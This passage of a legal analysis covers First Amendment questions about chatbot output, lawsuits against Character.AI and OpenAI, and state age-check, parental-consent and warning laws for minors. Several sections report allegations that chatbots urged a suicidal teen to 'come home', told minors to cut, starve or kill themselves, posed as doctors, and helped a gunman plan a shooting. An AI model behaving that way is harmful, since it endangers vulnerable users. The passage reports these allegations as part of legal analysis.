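The company still had to show that its users were receiving speech. It compared the characters to computer-controlled characters in video games, and conversations with them to conversations with people on social media. Conway replied that what mattered was *how* chatbots resemble protected media. The Supreme Court had given specific reasons for protecting games in *Brown* and curated feeds in *Moody*. She wrote that the company had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

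Garcia also argued that output is not speech unless someone intends to express something by it. The company answered that courts look for such intent only in conduct, such as burning a flag, and not in words. Conway agreed that the intent test was designed for conduct. But because courts use it to decide whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve protection, she inferred that speech itself must be expressive too.

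To decide whether the characters' replies were expressive, Conway turned to Justice Barrett's question in *Moody* about an AI tool that determines on its own which posts are hateful. She thought Character.AI's output resembled that example "at this stage of the litigation", and concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

Barrett's example fits the case poorly. She was asking whether a platform's owners had made an expressive choice, which matters if the owners claim a right to speak. Character Technologies was claiming its users' right to read, which in *Lamont* did not depend on the sender's rights. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right, but then tested that right by looking for a human speaker. There may be good reasons to require a human speaker, but Conway did not give any.

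### Defects in the app and ideas within it

The company also argued that Character.AI is a service, so product liability law does not apply to it. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. Conway followed a Florida trial court that had allowed a product claim against the ride-hailing company Lyft. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who claimed that the app's design distracted drivers. That claim did not depend on any idea the app expressed.

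Conway then sorted Garcia's complaints the same way. The complaints about sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide concerned content. Others concerned design, namely that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it.

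The lack of an age check or a report button is clearly a matter of design, because anyone can confirm it without reading a conversation. It is less clear whether the human mannerisms are design. The moving dots carry no message, but a character's stutter is part of its dialogue, and a novelist who writes "Uhm" to make a character sound nervous is making an expressive choice. A filter for indecent content has to judge what the words mean.

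Conway's explanation does not help with these harder examples. She reasoned that even if the conversations themselves ultimately harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged defects. But every message on an app is possible only because of the app's design, so this reasoning could turn almost any complaint about words into a complaint about a product.

The distinction works for report buttons, so Goldman goes too far in calling it illusory. He argued that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the government may not require them. That objection is now much weaker for an app that offers sexual conversation, because a month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check requirement for pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

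A month earlier, another federal judge had taken a very different approach in *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, an Illinois case about children allegedly addicted to video games. The plaintiffs said the companies could have removed the addictive features without changing any content. The judge compared this to telling authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers. Conway did not discuss the ruling, but she could have distinguished it, because the Illinois judge stressed that the games' human creators had intended the words and images they produced.

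Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, but dismissed the claim that Character Technologies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She let Garcia pursue Google both as the alleged maker of a component of the app and for allegedly aiding Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Goldman worries that the component-maker theory could make any company that supplies a model liable for harm caused by apps built on it.

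### The critics and the youth groups

Many free speech lawyers disliked the order. In *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Clay Calvert found it surprising and unfortunate that chatbot output might not be speech. Goldman considers it indisputable that words strung together are speech, and thinks the only reasonable question for a judge is who the speaker is.

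In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, a post republished by Libertarian Guide, Jane Bambauer repeated Eugene Volokh's example that if output is not speech, Florida's legislature could forbid ChatGPT to criticize the state's governor. Bambauer considers it obvious that such a ban would be unconstitutional. The example is persuasive, but it shows only that *some* laws about output must violate the First Amendment. A court could strike down that ban and still let a mother sue over what a chatbot told her son.

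Like Barthold, FIRE also objected that Barrett's questions are not law. It added that a conversation with an actor dressed as a *Game of Thrones* character would plainly be protected. That comparison helps the company less than it seems to, because an actor who knew that a boy was suicidal and urged him to come home might well be liable.

FIRE also argued that the order conflicts with defamation law. Several people have sued AI companies over false statements by chatbots, and defamation requires a false statement of fact. If output isn't speech, FIRE reasoned, it can't defame anyone. This is a difficulty for plaintiffs' lawyers, who may want to call output a statement in one case and merely a product in another. FIRE's other example, a 2024 ruling that blocked a California law on deceptive election videos made with AI, is weaker because the law restricted people from distributing the videos,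 and a person who posts a video adopts it as his own message.

Before the ruling, student lawyers at the University of Colorado had defended Garcia's position in a brief for three youth organizations. According to Grigic's summary in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, the students argued that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. They added that copyright law does not protect works that no human made, and that the First Amendment should follow the same rule.

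The copyright argument is the weakest of these. Copyright law determines who may own a work, while the First Amendment limits what a government may suppress, and the results often differ. For example, nobody can own a fact, but *Sorrell* treats publishing facts as speech.

The students' procedural argument was much better. They said a judge could not decide without evidence whether output is speech, and Conway in effect agreed. Evidence might have shown who wrote Daenerys's instructions, how much the company's training shaped her replies, and whether anyone there had tested how characters respond to a suicidal child. A judge needs these details if human choice has any bearing on whether output is speech, though critics who think all text is speech consider them irrelevant.

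### What remained after the settlement

A company that loses a motion to dismiss usually has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, explains that a trial judge can permit an earlier appeal on a debatable legal issue that controls the case, if the appeal might shorten the case. Character Technologies asked for that permission, but the parties settled in January 2026, and the case ended without an appeals court deciding whether chatbot output is speech.

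The order binds no other court. Even in *Garcia* it was provisional, because Conway could have changed her mind after seeing evidence. She held only that the company had not yet given her a good enough reason to call the output speech. People often wrongly describe the order as holding that output is unprotected. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death or whether a different design would have prevented it.

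FIRE had warned that early rulings can settle the law for decades. Its example was a 1997 decision that gave websites broad immunity under Section 230 for their users' posts. Hundreds of courts then followed that decision, but it came from a federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, and a trial judge's provisional order carries much less weight.

The order showed that a free speech defense may fail to end a chatbot case at the start. A company that can't get a case dismissed has to hand over documents and let its executives testify. Garcia's lawyers questioned both founders under oath. Many defendants would rather settle than go through this, and a run of settlements would change how companies design chatbots but leave the constitutional question open.

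Garcia asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defense for exploiting children through AI. Congress can create a right to sue, but it can't narrow the First Amendment by statute, so courts would still have to decide how far the right to sue could go.

### Kentucky's suit and the company's bankruptcy

Other families also sued Character Technologies. In AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, Calvert notes that Garcia's lawyers filed a similar case in Texas in December 2024 over two other minors. On January 8, 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued on the state's behalf. The state makes five claims against the company and its founders and seeks $2,000 for each willful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026).

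Kentucky alleges that the company marketed the app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and material about self-harm. Some characters were modeled on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. Others called themselves psychologists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. The state also accuses the company of collecting children's data without their parents' consent.

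Parts of this case could succeed even if chatbot output is fully protected speech. A promise that an app is safe for children is the company's own advertising, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Collecting data is not speech by a chatbot. The state would have a harder time winning penalties on the ground that the product "encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation, and psychological manipulation", because that would punish the company for what the characters said.

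A state can use the same conversations as evidence of deception or argue that the messages themselves are unlawful. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reports on an October filing in which Kentucky said that characters had sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves. Kentucky can use those messages to show that the company lied about safety, without asking a court to declare the messages unlawful. A state that wants to avoid the constitutional question would be wise to build its case this way, although the approach won't work against a company that makes no promises about safety.

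A few days after that filing, Character Technologies sought bankruptcy protection. The Character.AI Team (2026), in *An Update on Character.ai*, blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said the platform would close if no suitable buyer appeared. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) links the bankruptcy to the families' lawsuits. Bankruptcy normally pauses private suits against a company. States can usually keep enforcing their consumer laws but can't collect money penalties in the ordinary way. A company selling itself has little reason to pay for a long constitutional argument, so the next important rulings are more likely to come from cases against OpenAI.

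### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faces a growing number of suits by families. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes one that a Canadian mother filed in California after her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represented Garcia, announced three more in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

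Because ChatGPT is a general assistant, a verdict that made OpenAI more cautious could affect homework, medical questions and political research as well as companionship, so the readers' interest is broader than it was in *Garcia*. But OpenAI can hardly claim a reply encouraging suicide as its own message if it trained ChatGPT not to give one. It would do better to rely on its users' rights, as Character Technologies did, or to argue under ordinary negligence law that it took reasonable care.

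Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under its consumer protection law. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. A defendant can move a suit to federal court if the plaintiff's claims depend on federal law, but a federal defense isn't enough, even a constitutional one. State judges may therefore write many of the first rulings on whether a chatbot's output is speech, and the U.S. Supreme Court could review them only after the state courts finished.

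OpenAI's free speech defense is also disputed in litigation over a mass shooting that killed two people at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she responded that the company can't hide behind the First Amendment.

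The company's lack of knowledge could matter to both arguments. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), one of the few older media cases that a plaintiff won on appeal, the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. For the purposes of that ruling, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI makes no such concession. The best reply for the families suing OpenAI is that the publisher never saw its readers' plans, while a user who describes a plan to ChatGPT has sent it to OpenAI's computers. A court would then have to decide whether a company knows what its software has processed if no employee has read it.

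The shooting case could affect minors even though it isn't about a child's use of a chatbot, because the same issue arises when a child tells a chatbot about suicide. A ruling that processing a message counts as knowledge on the company's part would make it easier to hold companies responsible for ignoring a crisis, but would also give them a reason to monitor private conversations much more closely.

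### Is building a model itself expression?

Lawsuits over a death start from specific things a chatbot said. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, argues more broadly in its suits against Colorado and Minnesota that building a model is itself expression. If courts accept this, a company could challenge rules about how it trains a model without showing that any particular reply is protected.

FIRE's brief in *Garcia* gives the best legal support for the idea that a developer's training choices are protected speech. Federal appeals courts have repeatedly refused to separate the making of speech from the finished work, so a government that can't ban a book also can't ban writing it. FIRE compares a developer's choice of training material to the organizers' choice of marchers in the St. Patrick's Day parade case, one of the precedents behind *Moody*. Choosing different texts, or rewarding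 different answers, likewise changes what a model says.

But the cases about making speech all involve a finished work that is clearly someone's expression. Writing is protected because books are. If a chatbot's replies aren't speech, the training that produces them doesn't become speech just because people made decisions along the way. Designing a toaster also involves decisions, and it isn't speech. The parade comparison has a similar weakness, since spectators see the groups the organizers chose, while users never see the training data. The claim therefore still depends on whether a chatbot's replies are speech, which Conway left open.

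If chatbot output is speech, the First Amendment would still limit how states regulate training. An order to retrain a model so that it gives minors the state's opinion on a disputed subject would almost certainly face strict scrutiny. A ban on rewarding a model for keeping children in conversation would be easier to defend under Davila's reasoning about feeds.

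## 2025 and 2026: age checks and parental consent

A state that can't easily control what a chatbot tells minors may try to control whether they use it. It can require a parent's consent or ban minors outright, but either rule usually forces the company to find out which users are minors. In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld an online age check for the first time, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. That case was about pornography, and courts have since disagreed about whether states may similarly restrict access to lawful speech.

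### The Texas law on pornographic websites

Texas's H.B. 1181 applies to commercial websites if more than a third of their material is sexual and "harmful to minors", which covers only what is obscene as to minors. A covered site must verify that every visitor is at least 18, using government identification or "transactional data", such as records of a job or a mortgage. A site that knowingly fails to do so risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors get in as a result. At least 21 other states had similar laws when the Supreme Court ruled on Texas's.

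A trial judge had applied strict scrutiny and preliminarily enjoined the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filters instead. The Fifth Circuit had vacated the injunction under rational basis review, reasoning that minors have no right to see the material. Justice Thomas, writing for six justices, rejected both tests and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

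Thomas started from *Ginsberg*, which lets states keep such material from minors. He reasoned that a power includes the ordinary means of exercising it, and that checking age is one of those means. Texas requires proof of age for alcohol, tattoos, fireworks and marriage. A website can't look at a customer as a store clerk can, so an online age limit would achieve little without a check. He concluded that nobody, adult or child, has a right to see this material without first proving their age.

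Adults still have a right to see the material once they have proved their age, and Thomas accepted that the check burdens that right. But he considered the burden incidental, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He compared the burden to the one in a 1968 case, in which the Court upheld a ban on destroying draft cards even though it stopped protesters from burning theirs.

Thomas also considered the consequences of applying the other tests. Strict scrutiny would endanger the ID checks that stores selling pornography had carried out for decades without a challenge, because the Court had only once upheld a speech restriction under that test. Rational basis review would let a state use an age check as a pretext for suppressing speech. Texas itself admitted that it could not demand an affidavit from a visitor's biological parent.

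The Texas law easily passed intermediate scrutiny. Online gambling and car rental companies already used the same age-check methods. Texas did not have to show that filters would be less effective, or explain why it left out search engines and social media sites where children also find pornography.

### *Reno*, *Ashcroft* and the dissent

In *Reno* and *Ashcroft* the Court had applied strict scrutiny to federal laws meant to keep sexual material on the internet from children. Thomas wrote that those laws, unlike the Texas law, banned speech between adults. They treated an age check only as a defense, so a prosecutor could charge a website that had checked every visitor, and the site would have to raise the defense in court. In Texas the state has to prove that the site did not check. Thomas added that both sides in *Ashcroft* had agreed that strict scrutiny applied, and that the Court had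 relied on facts from 1999, when two in five American households had internet access. By 2024, 95 percent of teenagers had access to a smartphone.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, dissented. She agreed that Texas had a compelling aim and thought its law might even survive strict scrutiny if filters were less effective. But she objected that the majority had excused Texas from proving it. She called the law in *Ashcroft* a "near-twin" of H.B. 1181 because a site could avoid liability under either by checking ages. In her view, a law that makes it harder for adults to read protected material because of its subject burdens them directly. She thought Thomas's argument was circular because his definition of the adults' right already included the burden.

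Kagan had the better argument about *Ashcroft*. Whether an age check is a defense or something the state must disprove matters to a website, but the site asks adult visitors for the same identification either way. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* also finds it hard to reconcile the majority's two main holdings, that even adults have no right to see this material without proving their age and that bans and lesser burdens can face different tests.

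### Can a state check ages for lawful speech?

Thomas's reasoning works only if the state may keep the material from minors. In a footnote he conceded that for fully protected speech, the same test applies whether a law bans the speech or only burdens it. *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that the decision will have limited impact because no other kind of content is unprotected for minors but protected for adults. After *Brown*, a state can't simply add violence or dieting advice to that category.

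States defending broader laws have needed other arguments. Arkansas argued that a platform's decision to admit minors is conduct rather than speech. Ohio said it was regulating contracts with children, and Texas said it was regulating commercial speech. According to the Congressional Research Service, trial courts have sided with the challengers in most cases about minors' access to social media.

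Mississippi requires a parent's consent before a minor opens a social media account. A trial judge issued a preliminary injunction after finding that the law would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, because it cut minors off from everything on a site, harmful or not. The Fifth Circuit stayed the injunction, and in August 2025 the Supreme Court left the stay in place without giving reasons. Only Justice Kavanaugh explained his vote, writing that the law was probably unconstitutional. He had joined Thomas's opinion in *Paxton* that June, so at least one member of the *Paxton* majority did not think that decision justified a parental consent rule for social media.

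Florida did better with an argument that doesn't depend on *Paxton*. Its law bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms with addictive features, and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny, called the restrictions "an extraordinarily blunt instrument" and issued a preliminary injunction. In November 2025 a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit stayed the injunction. The majority also applied intermediate scrutiny, because it considered the law content-neutral, but found the law tailored well enough. The law doesn't restrict 16- and 17-year-olds, and keeps younger children only from creating accounts on platforms with those features.

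A Virginia law limited minors to an hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changed the limit. A federal trial judge issued a preliminary injunction against the law in February 2026, and an appeal is pending in the Fourth Circuit. The judge applied strict scrutiny because the law exempted certain subjects, and under that standard it was not enough that the limit might work. Another federal judge issued a preliminary injunction in 2026 against Nebraska's law on minors' access to social media.

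The results differ partly because Florida defined platforms by what they do, while Virginia's definition depended on their subject matter. A legislature that restricts access to chatbots can follow Florida's example, but only if it does not exempt homework helpers or news assistants by name.

### Ohio's divided ruling

Ohio requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before contracting with a child under 16, which includes getting the child to accept terms of service. Without consent, the company must deny the child access. NetChoice won a permanent injunction against the law in April 2025. On June 18, 2026, two of the three Sixth Circuit judges hearing the appeal, *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, reversed that judgment for different reasons. Unlike the appeals about Mississippi, Florida and Virginia, this one concerned a final judgment.

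Judge Eric Clay considered the law content-based, applied strict scrutiny and concluded that it passed. He distinguished *Brown* because California had kept children from particular content, while Ohio left every subject open to a child whose parent agreed. He also thought Ohio had better evidence, including the Surgeon General's findings on depression and body image. In his view, the harm came largely from unsupervised use, so a parent's involvement would reduce it. Telling parents about existing controls would not work as well, because parents can't set controls on an app they don't know their child is using.

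Judge Alice Batchelder voted to reverse because NetChoice had brought a facial challenge without the evidence *Moody* requires about the law's full range of applications. The parties had agreed to skip discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other. Batchelder did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, but she doubted that strict scrutiny applied.

Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He agreed with Clay that strict scrutiny applied but thought the law failed it because the law was both too broad and too narrow to be necessary. For example, a parent has to consent only once, so the law does little to supervise what a child does afterward.

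The case is weak authority that parental consent laws survive strict scrutiny, because only Clay reached that conclusion. Clay's conclusion also fits poorly with Thomas's statement in *Paxton* that strict scrutiny is fatal except in "truly extraordinary circumstances". Clay accepted Ohio's evidence because the link between social media and harm was "neither novel nor implausible", but Scalia wrote in *Brown* that the state bears the risk of uncertainty. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, calls the ruling an unusual setback for NetChoice.

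Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not assert the rights of the children who use its members' platforms. Clay reasoned that companies that profit from holding children's attention can't be trusted to speak for them. He cited an estimate that six platforms earned $11 billion from advertising to American minors. Ritz replied that a seller's wish to keep its customers makes it a good advocate for their right to buy, and that many other courts had let NetChoice raise users' rights.

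This disagreement matters more for chatbots than for social media. A social media company that cannot assert its users' rights can still assert its own right to curate posts, which Clay accepted. A chatbot company in the same position would have to prove that the output is its own speech, the argument that Character Technologies avoided in *Garcia*. If it could not, a teenager or a parent would have to sue. Clay described the conflict of interest as unique to the facts before him, but a companion app that earns money from children's attachment to it would have much the same conflict.

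NetChoice intends to take the case to the Supreme Court. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026), published on October 23, reports that the group had just previewed its upcoming petition in a filing.

### The Texas app store law

Texas went much further with its App Store Accountability Act of 2025. App stores must verify the age of everyone in Texas who wants to download an app or buy content inside one. A user under 18 must link their account to a parent's, and the store must verify the parent's authority. The parent must approve each download and purchase separately, and must approve an app again if it changes significantly.

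The act doesn't mention chatbots, but it covers almost every app, including chatbot apps. A 17-year-old in Texas needs a parent's approval to download ChatGPT or a companion app. She could still open a chatbot's website in a browser.

In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2025), a federal trial judge in the Western District of Texas issued a preliminary injunction in December 2025, before the act took effect. The judge compared the act to a law that would require every bookstore to check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's permission for each purchase by a minor. The judge applied strict scrutiny partly because the act exempted certain apps, such as those for college entrance tests, so a child could freely download an app from the College Board but not one from a newspaper. Texas had also said it wanted to shield minors from harmful speech, which is a reason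 based on content.

The state argued that it may regulate addictive or unhealthy products. The judge answered that the act also covered apps for exercise, meditation and therapy, and that Texas had no evidence that downloading an app without permission endangers a child regardless of what the app is. The judge added that the act would also fail intermediate scrutiny. One brief supporting Texas had cited suicides after conversations with chatbots. That harm might support a law about certain chatbots, but it does little to justify an age check for someone who wants to read the news.

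The Fifth Circuit reinstated the act in June 2026, and on July 6 the Supreme Court refused to block it, in an unsigned order that gave no reasons. NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) describes the order as at least a tentative signal in the law's favor, but not a ruling that the law is constitutional. Kavanaugh's statement about Mississippi shows how tentative such a signal can be. Texas can enforce the act while the lawsuits continue. Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have passed similar laws.

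### Three burdens that courts often run together

Access laws burden the minors they keep out. Even Clay acknowledged that some children would be unable to get consent and others would not bother to ask. Judge Rosenbaum, who dissented in the Florida case, wrote that Florida's law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all" online, which Ritz quoted in the Sixth Circuit. In *Paxton*, the Court did not have to weigh this burden because minors had no right to see the material, but it is the main burden when a law keeps a teenager from lawful conversation.

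Adults have to prove their age. FIRE's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* argues that Ohio's law requires this even though it regulates only children's accounts, because a company can't tell who needs a parent's consent without checking everybody. Clay did not discuss this when he described the law's burdens. Some adults have no suitable documents, and others will give up when a site asks for them. In *Paxton*, Kagan cited a finding that age checks cost a website at least $40,000 per 100,000 visitors. At that price, a chatbot company would pay $20 million to check 50 million users, which OpenAI could afford but a small developer could not.

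People who prove their age can also lose their anonymity, which the Supreme Court has protected as part of the freedom of speech. NetChoice complains that Ohio's law makes people hand over sensitive personal data before they can share or receive information. Clay wrote that the law raised no "meaningful concerns about muting valuable protected discourse". The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) found this astonishing, because a site can't apply special rules to minors without knowing who they are. In *Paxton*, Kagan warned that a website might sell its visitors' data, lose it to hackers, or be ordered by a court to hand it over. Thomas answered that websites and the companies that check ages for them have every incentive to protect users' privacy.

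Anonymity matters more to chatbot users than to most readers. A chatbot's records may contain a full account of a marriage or an illness in the user's own words, while a list of visited pages suggests what interests someone. But many users already log in with an email address and pay by card, so an age check reduces their anonymity less.

A state can reduce one of these burdens without reducing the others. If an app store confirms only that a user is over 18 and does not share a name, the chatbot company learns very little about that person, but adults still have to prove their age to the store and minors are still shut out. A parental override helps some minors but not adults. Software that estimates age from a face spares many adults from finding documents, but it will misjudge some people close to 18. Strict scrutiny would require a state to choose the least intrusive method that works.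 Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny, which does not require a state to choose the most private method, so he did not decide whether Texas allowed face scans.

### Four ways to restrict chatbots by age

These burdens fall on different people depending on the rule.

| Rule for chatbots | Minors shut out | Adults who must prove their age | Effect on anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age check for sexual role-play | All, but only from the role-play | Those who want the role-play | Serious for them, because the subject is intimate |
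| Age check for all use | None, if minors get their own version | All | Reaches every conversation |
| Parental consent | Those who can't or won't get it | All, in practice | May identify the parent too |
| Complete ban for minors | All | All | Reaches every conversation |

An age check for sexual role-play is closest to the one upheld in *Paxton* and the easiest to defend, provided that the law covers only material that is obscene as to minors. Thomas wrote that the Texas definition could not reach a PG-13 or R-rated film, so his reasoning would not support an age check for flirtation or declarations of love. H.B. 1181 is a bad model for a chatbot law because it depends on the share of sexual material on a website, and a chatbot has no fixed stock of material to measure. Courts also judge obscenity by looking at a work as a whole, and it isn't obvious what the whole is when a conversation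 has lasted for months.

A state could avoid the counting problem by requiring companies to keep explicit role-play switched off until a user proves their age. A general assistant that never produces such material would then not need to check ages. The state should not make a company check everyone just because its model could produce explicit text. The Supreme Court left open whether H.B. 1181 requires age checks for the harmless parts of a covered website, and whether such a requirement would be constitutional.

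An age check for all use is much harder to justify, even if minors may use the service after the check. An adult would have to prove their age before asking for a recipe or help with a letter to a senator. *Paxton* doesn't support this, because a state has no general power to keep such conversations from minors. The state could argue that the check is content-neutral and lets companies apply valid protections for minors, such as limits on late-night notifications. A court might then apply intermediate scrutiny, but the state would still have to explain why protecting minors in this way requires checking every adult. The state would have a better chance with a rule that covered only companion chatbots and defined them by their functions. A duty that applies only when a company knows that a user is a minor would not burden adults, but it would give companies a reason to avoid learning users'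 ages.

A parental consent rule fits Clay's reasoning when children use a product in secret. Sewell Setzer's therapist did not know about Character.AI, and a consent rule might have brought it to his parents' attention. But Ohio's law covers services on which users interact with one another, so it would not have applied to a product that offers only conversations with software. A consent rule for all chatbots would also cover a 15-year-old who wants to ask about contraception or violence at home, and she may need permission from the parent she is afraid of. Clay said his opinion did not endorse using parental consent to censor information about medical services. A consent rule that covered companion apps but not general assistants would avoid much of this problem.

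A complete ban for minors has the least legal support. The Eleventh Circuit's order for Florida comes closest to supporting one, but the majority relied on that law's narrow age range and coverage. A ban on all chatbots for everyone under 18 would lack those limits and would almost certainly fail in court. It would keep a 17-year-old from using a tool that adults use for schoolwork and political research, even if her parents approved. A ban on companion chatbots alone is a closer case. The GUARD Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed one for all minors. Such a ban would be easier to defend for 12-year-olds than for 17-year-olds, and easier if it covered products with specific features instead of all friendly conversation.

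## 2025 and 2026: required warnings and disclosures

A warning burdens young users far less than an age limit or a parental consent rule because it doesn't keep them off the product. Most of the burden falls on the company, which has to deliver a message it did not choose. Lawsuits over warnings mostly concern whether the required words qualify for lenient *Zauderer* review or face strict scrutiny.

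### A lawyer's advertisement and a clinic's notice

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients who had used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. He promised that clients who won nothing would owe no legal fees. Ohio reprimanded him, partly because he had not mentioned that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld that part of the reprimand. The justices reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly for the information it gives customers, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in leaving out plain facts about the terms of his service. They also concluded that Ohio did not need a survey to show that the advertisement could mislead, because many people don't know that legal fees and court costs are different.

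The Court limited this exception in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required two notices from pregnancy counseling centers, many of which oppose abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and give a phone number. Five justices held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services, not the clinic's, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". They thought the notice would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny, since California could have advertised its services itself.

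Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they had no license and no licensed medical staff. That was a plain fact about the center, but the Court thought this notice would probably fail even under *Zauderer*, in part because California had no evidence that women didn't already know it. The 29-word statement also had to appear in every advertisement, in as many as 13 languages in Los Angeles County, so a billboard that said "Choose Life" would have consisted mostly of the government's text.

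The majority added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible". States now cite that phrase in nearly every warning case, although the Court did not explain how a new warning could qualify.

### Commercial, factual and uncontroversial

In close cases, judges decide whether speech is commercial by asking if it is an advertisement, if it refers to a particular product and if the speaker has an economic motive. These are the *Bolger* factors, from a 1983 Supreme Court case. A statement is purely factual if it gives accurate facts and no opinions. The Fifth Circuit considers a statement uncontroversial if there is no good-faith scientific dispute about its truth and it isn't central to a current political or moral debate.

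In March 2024, the Fifth Circuit upheld graphic warnings about the effects of smoking over cigarette makers' objections. But it kept in place an injunction against a part of Texas's H.B. 1181 that required pornographic websites to post warnings about addiction and brain development, because it found those claims too contentious.

A required warning may be unconstitutional even if it mentions both sides of a scientific dispute. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, including a version that reported the federal government's contrary finding.

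### Colorado's pop-ups

Colorado passed its Healthier Social Media Use by Youth Act in 2024 and gave platforms two ways to comply. A platform could design its own way of informing minors, guided by standards that the state had not yet published when the law reached court. Alternatively, it could show a pop-up to users who said they were under 18, after an hour of use in a day or at any time between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and repeat it at least every 30 minutes. Either way, the platform had to help minors understand how social media affects the developing brain and their health, using peer-reviewed research or sources that the state had collected. Fines were up to $20,000 per violation, and each affected consumer counted as a separate violation.

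On November 6, 2025, about eight weeks before the law was due to take effect, federal trial judge William Martínez issued a preliminary injunction against it. In *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he concluded that the notices were not commercial speech because they were not advertisements, they described social media in general instead of a particular product, and the platforms had an economic reason not to give them. He thought that a company explaining what social media does to young people's minds would be giving an opinion on a matter of social, political and scientific concern. *Zauderer* review was therefore unavailable, and he did not have to decide whether the notices were factual and uncontroversial.

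Applying strict scrutiny, Martínez accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in telling young people about the risks, but said the state could have encouraged platforms to give the information voluntarily or given it to minors itself. The state was already building a collection of research for schools. Colorado answered that a lesson at school is no substitute for a notice at the moment of use. Martínez replied that the state had no evidence that its message would work better coming from the platforms.

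Colorado's lawyers raised a good objection to the first part of this reasoning on appeal. Weiser, Baumann and Towery (2026) argued in *Appellant's Reply Brief* that a strict use of the *Bolger* factors would make every product safety warning noncommercial, because a warning is never an advertisement and no company profits by giving one. They imagined a newspaper printed on paper that catches fire in the sun. A fire warning on it would plainly be about the product, not the news. The second part of his reasoning is also very demanding, because a government can nearly always deliver a message itself. If that alternative is always good enough, almost no required warning can survive strict scrutiny.

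The state was less persuasive about the science. It had relied on a 2023 advisory in which the Surgeon General saw "a profound risk of harm" to children's mental health, The Denver Gazette reported. Weiser and colleagues argued that the law didn't dictate a conclusion, so a platform that considered the research inconclusive could say so in its notice. After the glyphosate ruling, that argument may not be enough, and a notice reporting only that the evidence is mixed would do little for a 13-year-old. In a brief, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital rights groups called the required message "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026).

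*States, DC Urge 10th Circ. To OK Colo. Social Media Law* (Curley, 2026) reports that 43 states and the District of Columbia supported Colorado in its appeal, arguing that the law passed even strict scrutiny. But Colorado's attorney general dropped the appeal on December 2, 2026, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), a notice from a group that had filed a brief supporting NetChoice. The Tenth Circuit therefore won't review the injunction, which remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge.

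### Minnesota, California and New York

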